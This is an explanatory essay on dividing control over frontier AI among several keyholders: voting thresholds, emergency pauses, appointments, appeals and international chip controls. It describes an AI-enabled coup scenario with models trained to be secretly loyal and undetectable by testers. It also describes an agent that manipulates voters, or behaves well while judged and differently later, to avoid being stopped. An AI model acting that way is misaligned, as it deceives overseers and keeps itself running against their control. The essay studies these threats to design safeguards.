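Favouritism doesn't require advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that established companies can use their control of compute and distribution to squeeze new laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over compute gives those companies an opportunity to capture the regulator and could suppress academic and open-source research. A government could also shut out other developers without refusing anyone a licence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single government project to build highly capable AI, notes that the project might monopolise the compute others would need for a frontier training run.

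In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the most extreme abuse, a coup. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. A leader might also secretly train models that appear to serve everyone but obey the leader, or keep the most capable models from anyone who could resist.

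Their report illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under one official. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't detect the secret loyalty because his models are far better than anyone else's. The armed forces deploy drones and robots that run on those models, and he uses these machines to take over.

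If each new model in this story had needed approval from several outsiders, they would have had many chances to stop him, but the safety tests would have given them no reason to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power between people even when it does what its operators intend. Keyholders therefore need to check who can use a model, as well as whether it is safe. If only three officials had access to a model much better than any other, the keyholders could refuse to renew its compute licence until more people had access.

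### Objections to planning for a coup

A leader who wants to seize power can start by replacing the people who might object. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies as supervisors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but reply that some can't be removed by one person, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. This supports dividing the keys, since replacing three holders will take a leader longer and attract more attention than replacing one.

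Another commenter argues that preventing a human takeover could be a mistake if it made an AI takeover more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth as much of the future's value as an AI takeover. A measure that cuts the chance of a human takeover by 5 percentage points then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than half a point. Someone replying in the same discussion points out that anyone trying to seize power this way would have to trust AI systems that few people could check, which would also make an AI takeover easier. Some safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties, work against both dangers.

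Requiring more keyholders to agree before a model starts guards against both kinds of takeover, but requiring more of them to agree before it stops would leave a dangerous model running for longer.

The scenario also depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and on armed forces that deploy it without adequate safeguards. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. But a holder could engage in favouritism and extortion with today's technology, so there is a good case for dividing the power even if AI-enabled coups turn out to be far-fetched.

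### How many holders should agree

Suppose five people hold the keys. Each of them approves a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and refuses a safe one 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If three must approve, a dangerous model gets through when three, four or five of them make the mistake. The chance of this is

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or about 5.8 percent. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four people out of five. The same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.2 and 0.9 in place of 0.8 gives the chance that at least three holders refuse a safe model, about 0.9 percent.

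| Rule | Approves a dangerous model | Refuses a safe model | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Three of five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% | 3 |
| Four of five must approve | 0.7% | 8.1% | 2 |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 41% | 1 |

Requiring three of the five holders to approve makes it rarer, than with a single holder, both to approve an unsafe model and to block a safe one. Requiring all five almost eliminates false approvals but blocks two in five safe models. It also does nothing to prevent extortion, because any one holder can refuse to sign until their demands are met.

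The right number of approvals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one model in fifty is dangerous, so there are 49 safe models for each dangerous one. Moving from three approvals to four cuts false approvals by 5.1 percentage points but adds 7.3 points of false refusals. That is worthwhile if approving a dangerous model does more than about 70 times as much harm as refusing a safe one (49 × 7.3 ÷ 5.1). Moving from four to five is worthwhile only if the ratio is more than about 2,500. Three approvals might be enough for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, while four or five would make more sense for publishing weights, which nobody can take back.

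Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station stops the launch. Requiring unanimity works well there because an unnecessary hold may delay the launch by only a day. A body could require unanimity for AI too if a refusal led to a quick second review, but not if the developer had to wait months to apply again.

### When all five read the same report

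The calculation assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently, which they won't do if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose they all rely on one report from the developer. When a model is dangerous, the report hides the danger 10 percent of the time, and all five approve. The rest of the time they make independent mistakes as before. If three must approve, the chance of approving a dangerous model becomes

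0.1 + (0.9 × 0.058) = 0.152

or about 15 percent. A single holder who relied on the same report would approve 28 percent of dangerous models, so having five holders still helps. But the shared report has undone much of the gain. A unanimity rule suffers even more, since false approvals rise from 0.03 percent to 10 percent and the body still blocks 41 percent of safe models. Adding more holders can't bring the rate below 10 percent, because they would all believe the same report.

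Giving one holder their own inspectors doesn't help if that holder only casts one vote, because the other four still approve. If three of the five had separate sources of information, false approvals would fall to about 10 percent. Having the one holder with inspectors share the findings with the others would work better. If the inspectors uncovered four in five of the dangers that the report hid, and their evidence convinced everyone, false approvals would fall to about 7 percent.

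Holders can also all miss the same problem because they trained in the same field or use the same AI system to summarise a developer's logs. As a precaution, they can exchange evidence and then each write down a verdict before hearing anyone else's. This stops one confident holder from swaying the other four, but it won't help if the evidence is false.

### Starting, stopping and restarting

In an emergency, a body may not have time to reach three holders, so it makes sense to let one holder pause a model for a short time.

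The pause should be short, given the same error rates. If one model in fifty is dangerous and one holder examines a model and objects, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 2 percent to about 14 percent, which is high enough to justify a pause in most cases. If the other four then examine the model independently and all think it is safe, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent, and the pause should end unless the objector has evidence that the others haven't seen. But if at least three of the five object, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 69 percent, so restarting the model should require more than starting it did.

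A body with five holders could use rules like these:

| Action | Holders who must agree | If they don't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model on the developer's servers | Three | The model stays unreleased |
| Publish the weights | Four | The weights stay private |
| Pause a model for up to 72 hours | One | The model keeps running |
| Extend a pause | Three | The pause ends |
| Restart after an extended pause | Four | The model stays off |

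Before they vote on a restart, the holders should also see the developer's repairs, a written explanation of the cause, and the results of a new test with monitoring on. This would guard against a restart like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the leaders in charge misunderstood the problem.

A holder who can pause a model without the others' agreement could abuse that power. If a delay costs a developer $40 million a week, a 72-hour pause costs about $17 million, so the developer might pay a large bribe to avoid one. A holder could also bet against the developer's shares before ordering a pause. The body should ban its members from trading in AI companies and let any three of them end a pause early. If each holder could order only two pauses a year, five holders abusing the power could impose at most 30 days of pauses a year without extensions.

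Even honest holders make mistakes. If each of the five holders wrongly paused a model in one week out of a hundred, it would be paused unnecessarily in about 5 percent of weeks, or two or three times a year. That would be tolerable for a research model but not for one that helps run a hospital, unless the hospital had a replacement ready.

Chandra and colleagues also think a halt should be a pause followed by a review, with a fair procedure for the developer. They prefer this to an instant kill switch partly because developers would accept it more readily and partly because people could manipulate a kill switch. But a review can't undo what an agent does before the pause takes effect, so the body still needs fast, narrow stops for agents that could do serious harm within minutes.

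### Letting the people affected vote

The power could also go to everyone an AI agent affects. In the stakeholder vote of Chandra and colleagues, five supporters who spend 4 points each, or 20 in total, outvote one opponent who spends 36.

A side's support equals its total points multiplied by its effective number of backers. Five people who spend equal amounts count as five, so their 20 points become 100. The lone opponent counts as one, so the 36 points stay at 36. If people on the same side spend unequal amounts, their effective number is between one and the number of people on that side.

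After the vote, the agent receives a signed licence that specifies the model, a compute budget, a time period and the rules it must follow. The budget rises with the supporters' lead, up to a fixed safety ceiling. For example, if each point of the lead earned 100 chip-hours, a lead of 64 would earn 6,400, but a ceiling of 5,000 would limit the agent to 5,000. Voters can stop the agent or give it less compute, but they can't raise the ceiling. Support must also reach a minimum level, however weak the opposition, so that a handful of people can't authorise an agent that hardly anyone else has noticed.

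The vote depends on knowing that each account belongs to a different person. If the opponent in the example split the 36 points equally among three fake accounts, their support would triple to 108 and they would outvote the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues leave this identity check to some other system, and a public online vote would need a very good one.

They consider the scheme suitable for an agent that manages a city's power grid or a shared scientific computer, where the affected group is identifiable and most mistakes are reversible. They exclude catastrophic risks, which also rules out weapons and general-purpose consumer chatbots. The vote therefore couldn't decide whether to release most frontier models, although it could govern particular uses of them.

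Chandra and colleagues call the agent's manipulation of voters the central open problem. Suppose the agent in the earlier example needs a lead of at least 20 to keep running. If two of its five supporters leave, the remaining three have a support of 3 × 12 = 36, which equals the opponent's, so the agent stops. If it persuades just one of the two to come back, its support rises to 64, the lead is 28, and it keeps running.

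The agent could also do this without lying. People judge it partly by its past behaviour, so it could perform well while they decide and behave differently later. The scheme gives the agent no points to spend, and it bases compensation for harm on verified outcomes so that popularity doesn't affect who gets paid. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't solve the problem. AI systems have been more persuasive than expert humans in some experiments, so the vote would be safer if the agent couldn't discuss it with the voters.

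Chandra and colleagues' proof that the result reflects broad support also assumes that everyone knows how much each voter gains or loses from the agent, which is unrealistic in a city of a million people. A stakeholder vote also needs rules about keyholders, because whoever holds the key that signs the licence could ignore the vote. Chandra and colleagues suggest splitting the key among stakeholder representatives or giving it to a regulator or another trusted party.

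### Who appoints and pays the holders

If the same president appoints all five holders and can dismiss them, they may act as one. Staggering their terms helps only if the terms are long enough. With five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president could appoint three of the five by the third year in office. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, that would take more than one four-year presidential term.

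It would be safer for several authorities to appoint the holders. For instance, the president, each house of Congress, the courts and a scientific academy could appoint one each. A developer would then have to influence people with different careers and loyalties, and no single official could replace a majority of the holders. The holders might also share fewer blind spots, though some might know little about AI and need good technical staff.

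The body should also protect its members from dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They call for fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before members can work for a developer. Making the terms non-renewable would also remove members' reason to please whoever might reappoint them. But fixed terms give little protection if a president can dismiss members without giving a reason, as happened at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

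NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, that team has its own technical staff, managers and budget, because independence in only one of these isn't enough. For an AI body, they propose a pooled fund, which would prevent any single developer from cutting off the money. But if contributions were voluntary, the developers could all stop paying after an unpopular decision. A compulsory levy set several years ahead would be more secure.

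Independent members may still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Dividing a power among five people could make inaction more likely, because each can wait for another to act first. The body should record how each holder voted, including votes not to intervene, and have an outsider review those records.

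### Reasons, appeals and expiry

Even with good appointments, outsiders need to be able to challenge decisions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) finds concentrated power most problematic when the people affected can't understand a decision, negotiate, have it reviewed or switch to another provider. The unpublished US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 had several of these faults.

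If the body published the reasons for its decisions, other developers could learn what it expects, and it would be harder for the body to treat a favoured company leniently. The body could withhold the details of a security flaw for a fixed time while publishing the decision, the votes and the rule it applied.

Appeals can easily bias the body towards approval, because if only developers can appeal, only refusals get reviewed. Suppose that whenever the five holders refuse a model, its developer appeals to one judge, who errs as often as a single holder. The chance of approving a dangerous model then rises from 5.8 percent to about 25 percent, because the judge wrongly approves a fifth of the dangerous models the holders refused.

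One good way to limit this is for the judge to check whether the holders followed the rules and considered the evidence, and to send a faulty decision back to them instead of deciding whether the model is safe. Another is for the law to let a public advocate appeal against approvals. In either case, the judge needs a deadline of days or weeks, or a wrongly refused model may be obsolete before the developer wins the appeal.

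The body's powers should expire unless the legislature renews them. This gives legislators a regular chance to examine the body's record and close it if it has done more harm than good. But developers can lobby against each renewal, and if the legislature is deadlocked, the powers may lapse when they are needed. One compromise is to let the power to block new releases expire while keeping the power to order short emergency pauses for another year.

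If chips enforce the body's rules, there need to be limits on how the holders can change those rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures, and that an update could change who approves later ones. If three signatures were enough to change the holders, three of the five could permanently remove the other two. Requiring four signatures would prevent this, but requiring all five would let a corrupt holder block their own replacement.

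Corrupt holders could also sign a secret update that exempts one developer's chips. Anyone can confirm that the holders signed a particular update by checking the signature, but *Technical Options* notes that proving they didn't sign one would probably require hardware evidence from every device that contains the key. Secret updates would be harder to carry out if chips accepted only updates that come with proof of entry in a public record.

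### Holders from rival states

Even a fair national body leaves out people in other countries. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worries that if a single government controls the most powerful AI, everyone outside that country loses their say, whether or not there is a coup. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for a group of states to set the rules that chips enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same series, considers ways such a group could prevent abuse, including requiring consensus or a supermajority for changes, making updates expire, and keeping a baseline set of rules that would also serve as a bill of rights.

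Allies would find it easiest to share this power. Besides conditional access to chips, Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country. However, under his plan the joint project would eventually absorb the remaining projects, so outsiders would have no comparable developer to turn to if the partners abused their position. Allies also share many interests, so they may approve a dangerous model if it helps them against a rival.

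Rivals would bring different interests to the body, but they might vote for their own side regardless of the evidence. Suppose five states hold the keys, three must approve, and two always approve models from their own bloc. If the other three make independent mistakes at the rates used above, a dangerous model from that bloc is approved 49 percent of the time. If two states instead always refuse a rival's models, the body blocks 27 percent of that rival's safe models.

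Giving the United States and China a veto over each other's largest training runs would be fairer, since each could retaliate if the other blocked a safe run. But the country that was behind would lose less if both stopped. It could block every run until it caught up, perhaps by improving its algorithms with the chips it already had. The leading country would expect this and probably wouldn't agree to the veto.

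A government that expected a rival to help decide whether its chips could run would stockpile older chips without the controls, try to break the controls, or build its own chips, as China already does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes resistance from countries that worry about American dominance and "AI protectionism". Countries without large data centres of their own would have little influence unless the treaty gave them a vote.

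Rivals have checked each other before. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could check whether each side was keeping an agreed limit, but they couldn't veto its other military decisions. Rival states are more likely to accept something similar for AI, such as a fixed limit on the size of training runs, than a vote on whether each new model is safe. They can count chips and operations without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

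*International Security Applications* includes a simple model in which agreements between states could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the model simplifies what states want and limits them to all-or-nothing actions. Real states could cheat a little, delay an inspection or claim an emergency exemption. A treaty would need small penalties for small violations, because the other members might hesitate to shut down a country's data centres over one late report.

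If a state broke the treaty openly, the other keyholders could refuse to renew its chip licences. With monthly licences, its chips would stop working within a month unless its engineers had learned to bypass the controls. A state with its own chip factories could keep training on chips that the others had never controlled. Refusing to renew that state's licences would mostly be a warning to the other members that the limit no longer held.
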